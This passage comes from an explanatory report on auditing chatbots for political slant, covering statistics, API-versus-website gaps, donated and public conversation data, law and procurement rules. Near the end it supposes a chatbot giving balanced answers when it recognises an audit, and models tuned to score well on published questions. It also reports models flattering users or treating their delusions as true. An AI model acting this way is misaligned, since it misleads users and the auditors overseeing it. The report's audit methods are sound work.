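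This comparison needs more data than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it involves four groups of answers (old and new, left and right) and each adds noise. To detect a 5-point difference between the two sides' changes from a 50% baseline, the auditor needs about 3,140 independent answers in each group, or more than 12,500 altogether. The simple comparison would need about 3,140 in total.

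A significance test can detect a change without showing whether it matters. With 39,200 answers per version, an auditor can detect a 1-point shift that no user would notice. A 20-point shift in answers about how to vote by post could matter a great deal, even though it hardly affects the average. The experiments on opinion suggest that the effect on users depends on how one-sided the answers are and how much people already know about the subject, and a significance test measures neither.

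The auditor should therefore decide before the update, for each important topic, how large a change would be worth acting on, and then publish the range of changes that fits the data. Suppose 1,570 independent answers per version show a shift of 1 point to the left, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 points to the right to 4.5 points to the left. "No significant change" would be correct, but readers could easily take it to mean no change. The interval shows that a 10-point shift is very unlikely and that a 4-point shift to the left is still possible.

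## Can outsiders test the chatbot that people actually use?

Even a very precise audit may test the wrong system. Auditors usually send their prompts through an API, while most people use a website or app, where the model runs inside software the company has built around it. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that testing chatbots directly would have told them more about what voters saw in 2024. They used APIs because most chatbots strictly limited the number of questions and it was hard to stop past chats from influencing new answers.

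### How far apart are the API and the product?

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to the same model through ChatGPT's website, without logging in, and through the API. Through both routes, they asked each question three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 answers in total.

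The website and the API differed in accuracy by only two to four percentage points. On the safety questions, the API was more accurate without search and the website was more accurate with it. Depending on the test, an answer from the website and one from the API disagreed 10% to 16% of the time. Two answers from the same place disagreed 4% to 14% of the time, so chance explains much but not all of the disagreement between the website and the API.

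The sources differed far more. Of all the web pages cited in response to a question, only 4% on average appeared in both the website's answers and the API's. The researchers didn't measure how much the sources overlap between two batches of answers from the website, or two from the API, so some of this gap may also be due to chance. Even so, auditors who score the links in API answers would be unwise to assume that users see similar ones.

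An auditor can't make API scores match the website by adding a standard correction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, through the API as on ChatGPT's website. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, by a smaller margin. Each model had only 14 conversations through the API and 14 on the website, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

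The direction of the difference between the chatbot product and the API can also depend on the company. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, measured the share of answers that displayed only one type of source, such as manufacturers or product reviewers. For ChatGPT, the share was higher through the API (52.3%) than in the chatbot product (39.5%), but for Gemini it was lower through the API (4.2%, compared with 32.5%).

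None of these studies concerned party politics. The most relevant political comparison is a *New York Times* test of Grok, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, adding the system prompts that xAI had used for the public version at different times. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

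A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. An auditor who tested only that version would have missed the slant in the public one. The reporters recreated the public chatbot instead of testing it on X, so their results don't reflect anything else X adds. But they are good evidence that a few lines of instructions can make a product's politics differ from those of its underlying model.

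### What can each kind of access show?

An API is still the best tool for some questions. It lets an auditor request a particular version of the model, leave out memory and repeat a prompt thousands of times. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* notes that OpenAI's API also returns both the pages that a web search found and the pages that the answer cited. With both, an auditor can separate the model's slant from the search engine's.

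Researchers who build their own harness, as Hagar did, gain even more control. But Hagar's framework isn't designed to reproduce any commercial product, so his experiment doesn't show how much ChatGPT's own memory affects which sources it cites.

Testing the product itself takes more work. Encarnación's team used automated browsers with changing internet addresses and pauses between requests. Kirgis's team had research assistants copy and paste every message by hand. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) automated the ordinary steps a user would take and ran them on about 1,000 articles from each of 15 news outlets. Large product audits are therefore possible, at least when the task is simple and doesn't depend on a long conversation.

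A practical compromise is to run the main audit through the API and repeat a random sample of the prompts in the product. With 200 independent answers from each, the comparison would usually detect a gap of about 14 percentage points from a 50% baseline. This would catch a difference as obvious as the one between the two versions of Grok, but not a subtle one.

### How can auditors see real conversations?

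A product audit still uses questions the auditor chose. Researchers need records of real use to learn what people ask and what the chatbot tells them.

| Source of records | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-extension panel | Conversations from people whose politics are known from a survey | Misses phone apps, and few people agree to join |
| Donated chat histories | Past conversations, including those on phones | Donors can leave out whatever embarrasses them |
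| Public collections | Millions of conversations that any researcher can reanalyse | Unusual users and often old models |
| Company analysis | All traffic, including the effects of memory | Outsiders usually can't check it |

Panels need to be large, because many members will never ask a chatbot about politics. Hagar cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of registered voters said they used chatbots for election information. At that rate, a panel of 1,000 registered voters would include only about 110 such users, and fewer for each party or chatbot.

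Public collections are much bigger. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) combined three of them, totaling 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. WildChat, the largest, offered people access to ChatGPT models if they agreed to have their conversations released. LMSYS-Chat came from websites where people tried out and compared models. ShareChat gathered conversations that users had made public through share links. The users were real, but many weren't using a company's ordinary app, and people who publish a conversation probably think it is worth showing.

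About 3.9% of the conversations had political content. Most users wanted information or help with a draft or document, and few stated an opinion. This suggests that an audit using only ideological questions would miss most political use.

Zu's figure also helps interpret OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. If 3.9% of responses were political, fewer than 0.26% of those would show signs of bias. The upper limit is probably higher, because a long conversation counts as political even if only one message is. OpenAI can measure the share of political responses directly, but outsiders have to estimate it from a different set of users.

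The way people use chatbots can also change suddenly. After the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Donald Trump, political messages from American users became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme. Zu found no comparable shift among users elsewhere. If a chatbot adapts to its users, such a shift could change its average slant even if the company hasn't changed the model.

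### Why are conversations harder to donate than search pages?

A search query is usually a few words long, and the results page is mostly public links. A chatbot conversation may describe an illness, a dispute at work or a friend who never agreed to take part in a study. The chatbot often repeats these details in its replies, so removing the user's messages doesn't make the rest anonymous.

Deleting the private parts of a conversation can also remove evidence the auditor needs. Suppose a user mentions going to church and owning a gun, and later gets a conservative answer about taxes. An auditor who receives only the tax question can't tell whether the chatbot was adapting to the user. Software on the donor's own computer could score the conversation and send only the scores, but then nobody could rescore the conversation with a better judge.

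### Epstein's monitoring panel

Robert Epstein, who led the SEME experiments, has built a large panel of voters to record what technology companies show them. Epstein (2023), in *America's Digital Shield*, told a US Senate subcommittee that in 2022 the panel had preserved 2.5 million items, such as search results and suggestions, from the computers of 2,742 voters in ten swing states. By December 2023 the panel had grown to more than 13,000 voters in all 50 states and had preserved more than 66 million items in total.

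Epstein argued that monitoring has to use real people's computers because companies personalize content. Robertson and colleagues found little partisan personalization in Google's results, so the argument is weaker for search than Epstein suggested, though it applies more strongly to chatbots because they adapt more to each user.

Epstein also said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that without monitoring it would be able to shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. But a panel records what people saw, not how they would have voted if they had seen something else. To estimate the effect on votes, Epstein has to rely on his experiments.

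Those experiments don't make the higher figure of 25.5 million votes plausible. When Epstein's group showed people three rounds of biased results about Trump and Clinton, the VMP, roughly the change in the margin among undecided voters, was 22.6%. At that rate, moving the margin by 25.5 million votes would take about 113 million undecided voters, and only about 158 million people voted in 2020. Even 6.4 million would take 28 million undecided voters, all seeing results as one-sided as those in the experiment. Epstein attributes at least a dozen other methods to Google, but their effects can't simply be added because they would reach many of the same people.

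Epstein also said that Google turned off its political bias on the day three senators wrote to its chief executive. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused the change, since search results and voting reminders also change as an election passes. The archive could still be valuable if other researchers can analyse it against a stated baseline.

### What does the law allow?

Morosini and colleagues defend their fake accounts by citing *Sandvig v. Barr*, a ruling they date to 2018 but which came in March 2020. Christian Sandvig, lead author of the 2014 paper on auditing algorithms, was one of the researchers who brought the case. The researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test for discrimination, and feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal court in Washington, DC, decided that merely breaking a website's terms of service in this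 way was not a crime under the act.

This ruling gives auditors only limited protection. It doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned criminal law, so a company may still be able to sue for breach of contract. The company can also close the accounts. The ruling gave researchers no right to see any data, which they would need to study real conversations.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing systemic risks, such as risks to elections.

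*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains what data access researchers will gain. Under Article 40(4), researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch is already using this provision to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to data that is publicly accessible on the service. Since most conversations are private, Article 40(4) looks much more useful for studying slant.

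It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The law addresses risks in the EU, so a researcher studying slant in American elections may not qualify.

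### Neutrality rules for AI that the US government buys

The United States has no comparable right of access, but its government is setting political requirements for the AI it buys. A White House order calls for models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then worked on a contract clause to put the order into practice.

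Under the draft circulating in the summer of 2026, suppliers would have had to prove compliance and accept government tests or risk losing the contract, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the standards were vague and that models produce probable answers, not guaranteed facts. It wanted suppliers to be held only to commercially reasonable efforts. Palantir and Nvidia were also among the companies with concerns about the draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

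The GSA issued its clause around 1 October, after adopting some of the public's comments. Agencies can use it immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The Pentagon then issued guidance for its own buyers, as *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on 23 October.

A government test would have to choose a baseline, as any other audit does, but the government buying the chatbot is run by one of the parties being compared. The test could also miss the chatbot that the public uses. Agencies may buy a version with its own system prompt. Such a version can be much more neutral than the public one, as the business version of Grok is, so a supplier could pass honestly while its consumer app leaned heavily to one side.

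### What if the system changes during the study?

Experiments that academics ran with Meta in 2020 led to a dispute over whether they had tested Facebook's usual algorithm. During the experiment that gave some Facebook users a chronological feed, Meta temporarily changed the algorithmic feed to limit false claims about voter fraud. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes had reduced misinformation for the users who kept the algorithmic feed, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm did the same.

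The random comparison was still a valid measure of the difference between the two feeds at that time, but the changes made it less informative about Facebook in an ordinary month. Researchers can partly address this by reporting results separately for each period, but only if they know when the system changed.

Outsiders may not know whether a chatbot has changed since it was last tested. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August test of the same endpoint (the address to which programmers send requests). Under the same name, the model had produced roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but far more good than bad in October.

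An average score can hide a change in the chatbot during an audit. Suppose the measured slant is 0.1 for the first six weeks of a ten-week audit and 0.3 for the last four. The average is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, which doesn't match the slant in either period.

### Could a chatbot recognise the test?

A company could recognize some audits because they use a group of new accounts, send a burst of similar questions or reuse prompts that an earlier audit published. It could then give the auditor more balanced answers than it gives everyone else. TikTok's bans on bots show that platforms can detect at least some automated accounts, but they don't show that a platform would secretly change its answers for an auditor.

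Even without intending to deceive anyone, a developer that trains a model to do well on a published set of political questions may improve its answers to those questions more than its answers to others. The model may also answer differently when given a bare questionnaire, since that format can signal that a researcher is asking.

To check whether a chatbot behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, auditors can keep some prompts secret and ask about the same issue in several ways, such as in a survey question and in a request for help with a letter. They can also compare their results with answers from volunteers' ordinary accounts. If the chatbot is balanced on the published questions but slanted on similar secret ones, its published score is a poor guide to everyday use, even if no one tried to cheat.
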